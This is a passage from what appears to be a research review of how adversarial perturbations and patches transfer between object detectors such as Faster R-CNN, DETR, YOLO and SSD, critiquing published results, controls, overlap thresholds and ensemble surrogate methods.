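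Two other papers suggest that the backbone is important. *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (2022) reports that transfer is easier between detectors with the same backbone structure. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, studied defence instead of transfer. Their adversarially trained Faster R-CNN scored 19.0 under a direct attack on its classification loss, and 32.2 when they started from a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet and also changed the training recipe. They conclude that the backbone matters more for robustness than the detection-specific parts.

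### DETR and Faster R-CNN with the same ResNet

Nazeri and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples from DETR have limited transfer to Faster R-CNN. This is surprising if the backbone determines transfer, because their Faster R-CNN and two of their four DETRs used a ResNet-50. The other two DETRs used a ResNet-101.

DETR examples transferred to Faster R-CNN about equally well whether or not the two detectors shared a backbone. PGD examples from the two ResNet-50 DETRs lowered Faster R-CNN's AP on COCO by 0.178 and 0.175, and those from a ResNet-101 DETR with a finer feature map lowered it by 0.183. Examples from the basic ResNet-50 DETR lowered the basic ResNet-101 DETR's AP by 0.345, about as much as a direct attack did. The examples therefore transferred better to a detector with the same head and a deeper backbone than to one with the same backbone and a different head, the opposite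 of the result for Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet.

The heads differ more in this case, since Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet both use anchors and DETR doesn't. The Faster R-CNN used here also had a feature pyramid, which takes features from several depths of the backbone, whereas the original DETR uses only the deepest. A perturbation that ruins the deepest features could leave Faster R-CNN with usable ones from earlier layers.

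The two ResNet-50s may also have different weights. DETR's long training schedule may have changed its backbone more than usual, and Arakelyan and colleagues showed how much a backbone's weights help an attacker. Comparing gradients at the backbone's output and then at the pixels would show how much of the mismatch comes from the head and how much from the weights.

Nazeri and colleagues described transfer from DETR to Faster R-CNN as "limited", but its normalised rate under PGD, about 51% to 55%, was higher than the rates Xie and colleagues called significant. The same calculation for their VGG-16 Faster R-CNN and FCN gives 19% in one direction and 25% in the other. The two studies used different baselines. Xie and colleagues compared their result with losses of about 2 points between backbones, while Nazeri and colleagues compared theirs with nearly complete transfer among DETRs.

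Perturbation size probably explains much of the difference in level. Nazeri and colleagues let pixel values change by up to 10, many times the typical change under DAG. Random noise of that size would probably not cause the damage by itself, since in *Corrupting Attention* random noise of up to 8 per pixel value lowered a ResNet-50 DETR only from 42.1 to 39.9 mAP.

On KITTI, a set of driving photographs, the transfer rate under PGD rose to between 78% and 86%. But Faster R-CNN's AP before the attack was 0.553, well above DETR's, so it could fall further. When the basic ResNet-50 DETR was the surrogate, it lost 88% of its AP and Faster R-CNN lost 47%.

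### Other tests on detection transformers

*Corrupting Attention* also measured transfer between DETR and DINO, a newer detection transformer, both with a ResNet-50 backbone. DINO's encoder samples only a few positions in the feature map for each query, unlike DETR's. The paper's attack distorts these attention patterns and does not use the detector's output. The comparison attack, AFOG, raises a detection loss and learns where in the image to concentrate the perturbation. Both attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8.

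| Direction | Target's mAP, no attack | After AFOG | After the attention attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR to DINO | 49.2 | 17.81 | 12.19 |
| DINO to DETR | 42.1 | 13.20 | 12.35 |

The attention attack removed 75% of DINO's mAP and 71% of DETR's, so it transferred strongly and almost equally in both directions. It transferred even though the two encoders compute attention differently, which suggests that much of the damage passes through the features they receive from the backbone. But the two detectors share both a backbone design and a detector family, so we can't tell from this pair which matters more. Also testing the attack on a DINO with a Swin backbone would help separate the two effects.

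*Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced AFOG, collected results from earlier work on transfer from Faster R-CNN to transformers. The attacks in this table were all limited to 50 steps and to changing each pixel value by about 16. Without an attack, Yahn and colleagues measured 42.1 for DETR and 56.8 for a Swin-based detector, though the earlier work may have used slightly different models.

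| Attack | DETR, ResNet-50 | Swin-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| DAG | 28.6 | 50.7 |
| UEA | 28.5 | 50.7 |
| RAP | 24.7 | 49.5 |
| GHFD | 12.7 | 42.3 |

All four attacks hurt DETR more than they hurt the Swin-based detector. DAG, for instance, removed about a third of DETR's mAP and a tenth of the Swin-based detector's. DETR has a transformer head but a convolutional backbone, so this pattern again fits the view that the backbone matters most. GHFD, which attacks features inside the surrogate, did far better than the other attacks. But UEA is also designed to corrupt backbone features and did no better than DAG, so attacking features doesn't guarantee transfer.

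Yahn and colleagues also list an attack called GARSDC, which brought DETR down to 6.0. *Corrupting Attention* cites it as the strongest surrogate attack, but it is poor evidence for pure transfer because it took more than 3,000 iterations and Yahn and colleagues describe it in their text as working on the victim model.

### The same VGG-16, with unequal transfer

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, tested a broader mix of convolutional detectors with an attack called TOG (targeted objectness gradient). The version used in their transfer test raises the detector's whole training loss (objectness, box position and class) in ten PGD-like steps, changing each pixel value by up to about 8. The two SSD detectors and Faster R-CNN have VGG-16 backbones, while the YOLOv3 detectors have Darknet-53 and MobileNet. The table gives mAP on PASCAL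 VOC.

| Made on | YOLOv3, Darknet | YOLOv3, MobileNet | SSD300 | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 83.43 | 71.84 | 76.11 | 79.83 | 67.37 |
| YOLOv3, Darknet | 0.56 | 60.13 | 72.70 | 73.86 | 55.57 |
| YOLOv3, MobileNet | 74.62 | 0.43 | 73.27 | 75.27 | 59.10 |
| SSD300 | 56.87 | 42.85 | 0.86 | 38.79 | 50.36 |
| SSD512 | 56.21 | 46.00 | 58.00 | 0.74 | 35.98 |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.47 | 68.60 | 75.80 | 78.09 | 2.64 |

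The SSD detectors were the best surrogates for every target. Perturbations from SSD300 lowered the Darknet YOLOv3's score by 26.6 points, three times as much as those from the other YOLOv3, so sharing a head and family with the target helped less than using a good surrogate.

Faster R-CNN was the worst surrogate, even against detectors with the same kind of backbone. Its perturbations lowered SSD512's score by 1.7 points, while SSD512's perturbations lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 31.4. Chow and colleagues conclude that a shared backbone doesn't necessarily lead to high transfer.

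Input size explains part of this. SSD300 takes images of 300 by 300 pixels, SSD512 takes 512 by 512, and this Faster R-CNN takes 600 by 600, so perturbations from Faster R-CNN had to be shrunk to fit the SSD models. Chow and colleagues measured the effect of shrinking by testing Faster R-CNN on its own perturbations at other sizes. With a perturbation made at 600 pixels, it scored 2.64 mAP at that size, 15.07 at 500 pixels and 50.15 at 300. Shrinking could therefore account for most of the failure on SSD300, but it can't account for the failure on SSD512, since the perturbation was still very damaging to Faster R-CNN at 500 pixels.

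Perturbation size doesn't explain it either. Adjusted for image size, the average change per pixel was nearly the same for all five surrogates. Chow and colleagues also ran DAG on the same Faster R-CNN. TOG's perturbations were roughly 30 times as large overall as DAG's, yet both attacks lowered the YOLO and SSD detectors' scores by only 0.3 to 4 points. UEA transferred much better from this Faster R-CNN and lowered SSD512's score to 47.66, but it changed some pixel values by as much as 87. Chow and colleagues attribute its better transfer to this distortion.

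Gradient alignment at the clean image can't explain such a large asymmetry. A better explanation is that Faster R-CNN's perturbations overfit to details of that one detector. In both this study and the one with driving photographs, a one-stage detector was a better surrogate than a Faster R-CNN with the same type of backbone. However, the YOLOv3 results show that one-stage detectors aren't always good surrogates.

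The two studies differ in how well perturbations made on Faster R-CNN transferred. In one study they ruined the detections of a RetinaNet with the same ResNet-50 backbone, while in the other they hardly affected an SSD with the same VGG-16 backbone. The driving-photograph study took its models from two related toolkits, so its detectors may have had more in common, including starting weights and image scaling. It also allowed twice the change per pixel value and four times as many steps.

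In an earlier test, Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018), in *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, made adversarial examples on ImageNet classifiers, including a ResNet-50, and ran a Faster R-CNN and a RetinaNet with ResNet-50 backbones on them. The detections looked unchanged, even though the ResNet-50 classifier and the detectors shared a backbone design.

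The paper attributes the result to cropping, because one of its adversarial images stopped affecting the classifier when two rows of pixels were cut off. But Faster R-CNN crops the feature map, not the photograph. Rescaling the input and retraining the backbone for detection are more likely causes. The evidence is also thin, since the paper gives example pictures but no detection scores.

### From YOLOv8 to a Swin-based detector

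*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Pham, Vuong et al., 2024) reports strong transfer between detectors with very different designs. Perturbations made on YOLOv8x, the largest of five YOLOv8 models, cut the mAP of a Swin-based detector on COCO from 32.47 to 8.57 and that of Faster R-CNN from 27.90 to 5.32. If these perturbations were comparable to those in the other studies, the results would be a serious counterexample to the claim that transfer between backbones is weak.

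The attack has no limit on the change per pixel value. It follows the gradient of the detector's loss inside the detected boxes until the objects disappear or the image reaches a chosen level of distortion. Pham and colleagues measure distortion as one minus the normalised cross-correlation (NCC) between the original and altered images, which is the correlation between their pixel values. If a perturbation is unrelated to the image content, then

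$$\mathrm{NCC} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

where s is the standard deviation of the perturbation divided by that of the image. In one example, a photograph of a bear, the NCC was 0.9436 for the YOLOv8x perturbation. This gives an s of about 0.35. If the photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of 60, the typical change is about 21, more than the maximum change in most other studies. The perturbation from the smallest model, YOLOv8n, had an NCC of 0.9996, which corresponds to a typical change of less than 2.

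| Made on | NCC for the bear photograph | Swin-based detector, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 32.47 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.9996 | 17.22 |
| YOLOv8s | 0.9962 | 13.66 |
| YOLOv8m | 0.9925 | 10.69 |
| YOLOv8l | 0.9580 | 10.18 |
| YOLOv8x | 0.9436 | 8.57 |

Pham and colleagues suggest that larger models produce more general perturbations. The simpler explanation is that larger models are harder to fool, so the attack distorts the image more before it stops. Telling these explanations apart would require giving all five surrogates the same distortion limit.

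Size may not be the only factor, because even YOLOv8n's perturbations nearly halved the Swin-based detector's score. The scoring probably exaggerates this drop, because Pham and colleagues counted only detections with a confidence of at least 0.50. A detection whose confidence fell from 0.55 to 0.45 was no longer counted. Ordinary COCO scoring keeps low-confidence boxes, so the same change would lower the detector's score much less.

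The results also show the familiar pattern of stronger transfer between detectors with the same backbone. Perturbations from Faster R-CNN cut RetinaNet, which also used ResNet-50, from 22.90 to 0.60 mAP, close to the 0.30 that a direct attack achieved. The same perturbations left the Swin-based detector at 12.70 mAP and YOLOv8x at 13.96.

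## Adversarial patches carried from one detector to another

Unlike the pixel perturbations in the previous section, a patch covers part of the object, so a detector may miss a person behind it even if the pattern has no adversarial effect. A drop in AP is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much a plain patch of the same size would have lowered AP. Results for pixel perturbations may also not hold for patches, because patches have no limit on contrast and usually have to work on many images.

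### What a plain patch does

Wu and colleagues trained a patch to hide people and also tested it on other objects from PASCAL VOC. It cut AP for aeroplanes from 77.5 to 2.0, but a plain grey patch cut it to 3.0, so this drop is weak evidence that the adversarial pattern transfers between classes. For television sets, the adversarial patch cut AP from 75.4 to 12.4 and the grey patch only to 61.8, so the pattern caused most of that drop.

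The choice of control also matters. On a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, AP for people in COCO photographs was 82.2 without a patch. It fell to 59.8 with a patch of random noise, 51.6 with a crop of a Seurat painting that resembles one of the adversarial patches, and 50.0 with plain grey. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, found that medium grey affected all 28 detectors they tested. They suspect this is because training software often uses this shade to fill gaps around and between images. If so, a grey patch reduces detection slightly more than covering the object would by itself, which makes it a strict control.

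How much AP drops when a patch covers part of an object also depends on the photographs. In *DePatch* (2024), a noise patch lowered AP to 96.2 on INRIA, a set of pedestrian photographs, and to 89.2 on COCO, where many of the people are only partly visible. Both scores started near 100 because the test used each detector's own confident boxes on the clean images as the ground truth.

The best control matches the adversarial pattern in everything except the optimisation. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) comes close. Its patterns consist of coloured cells, and the attack moves the cells without changing the palette. The control has the same number of cells in the same colours, but places them randomly. When the patterns covered part of each person in COCO photographs, YOLOv10b had an AP of 0.45 with the random patterns and 0.39 to 0.42 with the optimised ones,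 so optimisation lowered AP by at most 0.06. When the patterns covered all the clothing of computer-rendered people, optimisation lowered AP by 0.32 to 0.43.

Some early studies avoided the problem by placing the patch away from the object, but they reached opposite conclusions about transfer. *DPatch* (2018) reports that patches made on Faster R-CNN worked on YOLO and vice versa. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors* (2018) found that attacks barely transferred between four one-stage and four two-stage detectors. The second study's patches were too faint to notice, which may explain the difference.

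### Four detectors in both directions

Wu and colleagues made patches on two one-stage detectors, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, and two versions of Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. The R50-C4 version takes features from one depth of the backbone, while the R50-FPN version has a feature pyramid. The table gives AP for people, and the brackets show how much lower AP was with each adversarial patch than with the grey patch.

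| Patch | R50-C4 | R50-FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| Made on R50-C4 | 24.5 (21.4) | 31.4 (18.6) | 37.9 (10.1) | 57.6 (8.0) |
| Made on R50-FPN | 20.9 (25.0) | 23.5 (26.5) | 22.6 (25.4) | 40.2 (25.4) |
| Made on YOLOv2 | 21.1 (24.8) | 21.5 (28.5) | 10.7 (37.3) | 18.1 (47.5) |
| Made on YOLOv3 | 28.3 (17.6) | 31.5 (18.5) | 20.0 (28.0) | 17.8 (47.8) |

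The YOLOv2 patch transferred very well. It lowered R50-FPN's AP to 21.5, below the 23.5 that R50-FPN's own patch achieved, and lowered YOLOv3's AP almost as much as YOLOv3's own patch did. The R50-C4 patch was much weaker against YOLOv3. It lowered AP by 24 points, but a plain grey patch alone accounts for 16 of them.

Wu and colleagues conclude that YOLO patches transfer to Faster R-CNN, while Faster R-CNN patches are not very effective against YOLO. This is clearly true of the R50-C4 patch, but much less so of the R50-FPN patch, which lowered every detector's score in the table by about 25 points more than a grey patch did. By the same measure, it lowered YOLOv3's score more (25.4 points) than the YOLOv3 patch lowered R50-FPN's (18.5). The raw scores give the opposite impression because covering people with grey lowered R50-FPN's score by twice as many points as YOLOv3's.

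The largest difference between the two directions of transfer is within the YOLO family. The YOLOv2 patch lowered YOLOv3's score by 47.5 points more than a grey patch did, while the YOLOv3 patch lowered YOLOv2's by 28.0 more. Detector family also doesn't explain why the R50-FPN patch was three times as effective against YOLOv3 as the R50-C4 patch, since both surrogates are two-stage detectors with the same type of backbone.

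### Retrained copies and ensembles

Wu and colleagues tested how much a patch depends on one set of weights by retraining each detector and attacking it with patches made on the original, downloaded version.

| Patch made on | AP of the original | AP of the retrained copy | Retrained copy with a grey patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| R50-C4 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 49.6 |
| R50-FPN | 23.5 | 19.6 | 50.8 |
| YOLOv2 | 10.7 | 7.5 | 47.1 |
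| YOLOv3 | 17.8 | 36.1 | 57.5 |

Three of the four patches worked at least as well on the retrained copy as on the original. In the bias-based account, these patches therefore had almost no noise-dependent component. By contrast, the perturbations that He and colleagues split into components lost about a third of their success on retrained classifiers. One likely reason for the difference is that a patch has to work on thousands of images under random changes of brightness and angle, which discourages reliance on one network's quirks, much as input diversity does.

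On the retrained YOLOv3, the patch made on the original YOLOv3 lost more than half of its effect beyond that of a grey patch. The YOLOv2 patch worked better, lowering the retrained model's accuracy to 25.7. But the retrained model was also 7 points less accurate without a patch, so its training probably differed in more than the random starting weights.

Wu and colleagues also trained patches on several detectors at once by summing their losses. Against R50-C4, which was not in any ensemble, a patch trained on YOLOv2 and R50-FPN together reached 20.0, slightly better than a patch trained on either alone. Against YOLOv3, it did much worse than the YOLOv2 patch, reaching 39.0 compared with 18.1. Even a patch trained on YOLOv3 itself, together with YOLOv2 and a retrained R50-FPN, left YOLOv3 at 29.8.

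The patch trained on YOLOv2 and R50-FPN behaved much like the one trained on R50-FPN alone, scoring within 2 points of it on seven of the eight detectors, counting retrained copies. The ensemble loss may explain this. It adds up the penalties for every candidate box of every detector without weighting, so a detector with many high-scoring candidates can dominate the training. If that happened here, these results are evidence against summing the losses unweighted, not against ensembles in general. The next section covers later methods.

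### Why the two directions differ

Patches can transfer better in one direction than the other if one detector is more sensitive to them. Similarity alone can't explain such a difference because it is the same in both directions. A rough measure of sensitivity is how far a detector's own patch lowers its AP below the value with a grey patch. The drop was 21 to 27 points for the Faster R-CNNs and 37 to 48 for the YOLO detectors. Sensitivity alone would therefore make patches transfer better from Faster R-CNN to YOLO than the reverse. For R50-C4 they transferred worse, so the cause is probably the patch made with that surrogate.

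Three of the explanations in earlier sections could account for a poor surrogate: the patch might have overfitted to the surrogate, might rely on features that other detectors don't use, or might have a large architecture-dependent component. In each case, it should still be the most effective patch against that surrogate. But the R50-FPN and YOLOv2 patches both did more damage to R50-C4 than its own patch did, and the YOLOv2 patch did more damage to R50-FPN than R50-FPN's own patch did. Training on the Faster R-CNNs evidently didn't produce the strongest patch even for those detectors.

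Another result from Wu and colleagues suggests that the training was at fault. They took the finished YOLOv2 patch, which had lowered R50-FPN's AP to 21.5, and trained it further on R50-FPN. The retrained patch lowered R50-FPN's AP only to 24.2, and YOLOv3's AP with the patch rose from 18.1 to 31.6. Training on R50-FPN thus made the patch less effective even against R50-FPN, so the training loss was a poor guide to AP in the test.

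The Faster R-CNN loss covered only the first stage's objectness scores, but the test measured AP for people, which also depends on the second stage. The YOLO loss lowered the "person" score itself, so it was much closer to what the test measured.

Wu and colleagues also handled resolution differently for the two detector families. They trained the Faster R-CNN patches on images with a shorter side of 250 pixels and tested Faster R-CNN at 800, so the patch was about three times as large in pixels during the test. For the YOLO detectors, they used the same image size in training and testing. They report that the low training resolution made the Faster R-CNN patches more effective, so it may not have been harmful, but the two families' patches were trained under quite different conditions. Scale can affect how well a patch works. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*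 (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that patches trained on images of about 600 pixels do poorly on driving images of 1,200 pixels or more, in which pedestrians fill a smaller part of the picture.

Results from *DePatch* show that the stronger direction of transfer between the same detectors can change with how the patch is trained. The standard version disrupts random parts of the patch during training. The second version also trains on random wrap-around crops, so that the pattern works when repeated. The table gives AP on INRIA, where every detector again scores near 100 before the attack.

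| Direction | Standard version | With random crops |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN to YOLOv2 | 35.0 | 43.9 |
| YOLOv2 to Faster R-CNN | 55.0 | 40.0 |
| Faster R-CNN to YOLOv5 | 39.4 | 50.3 |
| YOLOv5 to Faster R-CNN | 53.7 | 39.1 |

With the standard version, Faster R-CNN was the better surrogate, contrary to what Wu and colleagues found. Its patch did slightly more damage to YOLOv5 than YOLOv5's own patch, which left it at 40.3. With random crops, the YOLO detectors were the better surrogates. The transfer test has no plain patch as a control, but occlusion alone can't explain the reversal, since covering a person with a patch of the same size lowers a given detector's score equally in both columns. The asymmetry in transfer between two architectures therefore depends partly on the attack.

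*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a matrix of transfer scores for seven YOLO detectors and Faster R-CNN. The scores differ greatly with the direction of transfer. Between YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN on INRIA, the score is 1.15 in one direction and 44.25 in the other. The matrix might have helped to settle which direction is usually stronger, but its headings and the accompanying text disagree about which detectors are the surrogates. According to the text, Faster R-CNN patches are highly effective against YOLOv2 and the reverse transfer is weak. According to the headings, the opposite is true.

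### Twenty-eight detectors

In a much larger comparison, Bayer and colleagues trained ten patches on each of 28 fast detectors, using the INRIA photographs, and tested all 280 patches on every detector. The detectors were YOLO versions 7 to 10, the variant YOLO-NAS, and the transformer-based RT-DETR. All used the official weights trained on COCO, so differences in training data were probably small. Each patch had the same position and relative size on every person.

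Among related detectors, larger surrogates usually produced patches that transferred better. The best patches came from the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models, and the two smallest YOLOv8 models produced some of the worst. The ranking was similar on COCO, even though Bayer and colleagues had trained the patches on INRIA. Patches of uniform noise had a negligible effect on INRIA, so covering people explains little of the adversarial patches' effect there.

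Pham and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, also found that larger YOLOv8 models were better surrogates, but their larger models produced larger perturbations, which may have helped the attacks transfer. Bayer and colleagues avoid this problem because their patches all covered the same share of a person. They don't test why larger models are better surrogates. A large detector may be harder to fool, so that only a pattern that interferes with widely shared features succeeds.

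YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR were poor surrogates both for other detectors and for themselves. Patches from almost every other group did more damage to YOLO-NAS than its own patches did, and the same was broadly true of RT-DETR. As with R50-C4, this doesn't look like overfitting. Bayer and colleagues used the same number of training rounds and learning rate for every detector, and these settings may have been poorly suited to some of them.

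The training objective could also affect transfer. For most detectors, the loss was the highest class score among all the boxes. YOLOv10 has one head that predicts many boxes per object and another that predicts only one, and its loss added the highest score from each head. Training against both kinds of head might help a patch transfer, but YOLOv9 patches transferred about as well without it.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* used only YOLOv10b as a surrogate, so it can't show whether transfer is equal in both directions, but it does compare optimised patterns with matched random ones. Across YOLO versions 9 to 12, the optimised patterns lowered AP by an average of 0.37 more than the random ones. The extra loss was 0.51 for YOLOv10s and 0.50 for YOLOv9s, but only 0.18 for YOLOv9e, a much larger model. Sharing a version number with the surrogate therefore mattered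 less than the target's size. Some of the smallest models also lost relatively little, which the study attributes to differences of about 20 AP points in their scores on the random patterns.

### How much overlap counts as a detection

Another difficulty is that success rates depend on how closely a predicted box has to match the true one. Suppose a person fills a 200 by 400 pixel box and the attacked detector draws a 200 by 190 pixel box around the upper body. The IoU is 38,000/80,000, or 0.475. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the attack counts as a success even though the detector has found the person.

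*AdvSerial* reports success rates at several thresholds for patches made on YOLOv2. The table shows the results on Faster R-CNN for a plain white pattern, two earlier patches (AdvPatch and AdvReal) and the study's own.

| Pattern | IoU 0.1 | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.7 | IoU 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5.1% | 5.5% | 13.0% | 72.3% |
| AdvPatch | 21.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 89.0% |
| AdvReal | 22.1% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 93.1% |
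| AdvSerial | 76.6% | 79.2% | 80.2% | 92.8% |

At a threshold of 0.9, plain white counts as a success 72% of the time, and 99% of the time on YOLOv2. Few boxes fit a person that closely, so the success rate at this threshold mostly measures ordinary imprecision in how detectors place boxes. As the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.7, AdvReal's success rate rises by 31 points and plain white's by only 8. So in many of AdvReal's successes at 0.7, the patch shifted or shrank the box without hiding the person. The success rate of the study's own patch barely changes over the same range, so that patch appears to remove boxes altogether.

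Cao and colleagues argue that both AP and the usual success rate exaggerate attacks, because a patch can break one good box into several poor ones, none of which reaches the threshold. AP then falls both because the detector loses a correct box and because it gains several false ones. They propose a stricter test that counts a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches the true box.

Cao and colleagues' final score, however, counts an image as a success if at least one person in it is hidden. If every image showed five people, each independently hidden 10% of the time, 41% of images would count as successes. In a crowd, though, a neighbour's box can touch a hidden person's true box and turn a success into a failure. So this score isn't comparable with per-person success rates either. The best transfer they report to an unseen detector is 52% by this score.

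### Between YOLO and detection transformers

The gap mentioned earlier comes from the transfer matrix in *AdvSerial*. Patches made on Deformable DETR, a DETR variant, fooled YOLO detectors about 74% of the time, while patches made on YOLO detectors fooled Deformable DETR 16% to 62% of the time. The YOLO patches also fooled Faster R-CNN only 3.8% to 29.9% of the time. The lowest of these rates is below the 5.5% for a plain white pattern at the usual threshold, so in that case the patch may not have transferred at all.

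The figures for Faster R-CNN conflict with the table above, in which a YOLOv2 patch fooled it 79.2% of the time at the usual overlap threshold. The choice of threshold can't explain the gap, because the table's rate is at least 76.6% at every threshold. Different image sets don't seem to explain it either, because nearly all the percentages in both sets of results correspond to whole numbers of images out of 525, although the study describes a digital test set of 3,696. The two results may come from different patches or confidence thresholds, or one of them may be wrong.

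*AdvSerial* doesn't mention the conflict. Its table contains at least one error, since the rate for another patch falls from 22.86% to 22.48% when the overlap threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and a stricter threshold can't reduce the number of misses with the same detections. The matrix fits the study's other evidence better, because the seven earlier YOLOv2 patches fooled Faster R-CNN only 20% to 30% of the time at the usual threshold. But neither figure is reliable enough to show how well YOLO patches transfer to Faster R-CNN.

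*Patch of Invisibility* (2023), an independent study, found a similar asymmetry between YOLO and DETR. The study made patches by searching the outputs of an image generator, without using the detectors' gradients. A patch made on a DETR model lowered the AP of three small YOLO models from 93–100 to 44–46. Patches made on those YOLO models lowered the DETR model's AP only from 95.4 to 77–80.

Much of this gap arises because the YOLO models are more sensitive to patches than the DETR is. The DETR lost only 38 points to its own patch, while the YOLO models lost 65 to 77 points to theirs. The DETR's patch caused 64% to 74% of the loss that the YOLO models' own patches caused, and the YOLO patches caused 40% to 48% of the loss that the DETR's own patch caused. The two directions of transfer differ by a factor of about three in raw losses, but by only about one and a half in these shares.

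Some of the rest is probably due to the patches covering people. The study didn't test a plain patch, but it did test patterns made by randomly searching over pixels, and these hardly worked as attacks. When moved between the DETR and Tiny-YOLOv3, they lowered the DETR's score by about 7 points and Tiny-YOLOv3's by about 27.

RT-DETR was one of the worst surrogates in the study by Bayer and colleagues, so a transformer-based design doesn't always make a detector a good surrogate. The three studies used different transformers, different YOLO models and different losses. *AdvSerial* lowered the score of the box that best matched the person, *Patch of Invisibility* lowered a sum over all detected people, and Bayer and colleagues lowered the single highest score. The choice of loss could matter more for DETR than for YOLO, because when a patch suppresses one DETR slot, another can detect the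 same person. None of the studies tested this by training patches on the same transformer with different losses.

*AdvSerial* concludes from its matrix that patches mainly exploit "family-specific inductive biases", or architecture bias. It tested neither this claim nor its explanation based on mismatched heads and training objectives. The detectors in the matrix differ in backbone, head and size at once, and Faster R-CNN needs about 32 times as much computation per image as YOLOv2. The study's analysis of internal features compared clean and attacked images on YOLOv5 with a patch made for YOLOv5, so it can't show why a patch fails on another detector.

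A bias common to the YOLO family doesn't fully explain other results in the study. With the YOLOv2 patch, YOLOv8n still found 63.8% of people and YOLOv10n 67.1%, but YOLOv12n found 92.4%. YOLOv12n is a one-stage YOLO detector like the others, but its backbone relies on attention. The backbone may therefore explain the difference better than the family does, though the newer model may simply be more robust. To separate these explanations, one could train several detectors with the same backbone and different heads, and several with the same head and different backbones, then make patches on all of them with the same loss and image size.

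## Whether several surrogates or varied inputs close the gap between architectures

Two remedies for weak transfer can also test its causes. If adversarial examples fail on other detectors because of components tied to the surrogate's architecture, attacking several different detectors at once should help more than attacking several copies of one. If they fail because they overfit a single model, varying the images, the patch or the model during an attack on one detector should also help. Both explanations can be true. A remedy can also raise success equally on all targets, leaving the gap between architecture families unchanged.

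### A bound on the risk for unseen models

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, treat the choice of surrogates as a sampling problem. The surrogates come from one distribution of models, S, and the possible targets come from another, T. The risk R of an adversarial example x̂ is its average loss over a distribution, where the loss is high if the attack fails. The risk on the targets splits into two parts:

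$$R_T(\hat x) = R_S(\hat x) + \big[R_T(\hat x) - R_S(\hat x)\big]$$

The attacker can reduce the risk on the surrogates but can't observe the gap in the brackets. In the simplest version of the result, for losses between 0 and 1, the gap is at most

$$D = \sup_{\hat x \in X_r} \big|R_T(\hat x) - R_S(\hat x)\big|$$

Here X_r contains every permitted image with a surrogate risk of at most r. D is therefore the largest difference in risk among examples that work well enough on the surrogates. Since the attacker has only K surrogates, the full bound also allows for sampling error:

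$$R_T(\hat x) \le \max_{\lVert e\rVert_2 \le \rho} \hat R_S(\hat x + e) + D + C_K$$

R̂_S is the average loss on the K surrogates, and e is a small extra change to the image. The maximum is low only if the attack keeps working throughout a small neighbourhood of x̂. C_K allows for sampling error and shrinks as K grows. The bound holds with a chosen probability.

Suppose C_K is negligible and the first term is 0.1. If D is 0.2, the attack fails on at most 30% of targets on average. If the targets come from a detector family with no surrogate, D could be 0.95, and the bound would exceed 100% and be uninformative. More copies of the same surrogates would reduce C_K but not D. To reduce D, the attacker has to change the kinds of model used as surrogates.

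The bound assumes that the surrogates are independent draws from S and that a single parameter space can describe all the models. More general versions are based on distance measures that require S to give some probability to every kind of model in T, and this requirement isn't met when T includes a model family that S leaves out. The independence assumption is also doubtful in the paper's experiments, where many surrogates are successive snapshots from one training run.

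Transfer can still succeed when D is large, because the result is only an upper limit. The result also concerns the average target, so one detector may resist an attack that works on most others. Nobody can calculate D for unknown targets, and Zheng and colleagues use it as a guide to choosing surrogates. They prove the result for classifiers, but the simple version would also apply to detectors if the loss is 1 when the detector still finds the object and 0 when it doesn't.

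### Removing a family from the surrogates

Zheng and colleagues tested how the variety of surrogates affects transfer, using five ImageNet classifiers: two ordinary convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T), an ordinary transformer (ViT-B), an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained transformer (XCiT-S). They trained each classifier a little further and saved 40 snapshots of it as surrogates. They then removed one classifier's snapshots at a time and measured attack success on unseen targets of the same kind. The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 4.

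| Group removed | Success on that group, all surrogates | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional | 80.3% | 47.8% |
| Ordinary transformer | 42.6% | 35.2% |
| Adversarially trained convolutional | 24.9% | 23.7% |
| Adversarially trained transformer | 20.2% | 16.6% |

Removing only half of a group's snapshots made little difference. This fits the prediction that adding another architecture helps more than adding snapshots of the same one, although using more snapshots of every network also raised the average success rate.

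The drops were unequal partly because of which networks remained. Removing the ordinary convolutional group took away two of the five base networks, while removing ViT-B left ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows from transformer designs. In a further test, ConvNeXt-T alone did about as well as separate convolutional and transformer surrogates. Hwang and colleagues had also found that it clustered with a transformer. A surrogate's family label therefore doesn't reliably predict which targets it can represent.

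The same study also shows how varied models and varied inputs combine. DRAP, the paper's full method, uses all the snapshots and seeks flat regions of the loss. The other two attacks use only the five original networks.

| Attack | Convolutional targets | Transformers and similar designs |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 40.4% | 13.1% |
| Input diversity | 53.1% | 27.1% |
| DRAP | 80.3% | 42.6% |
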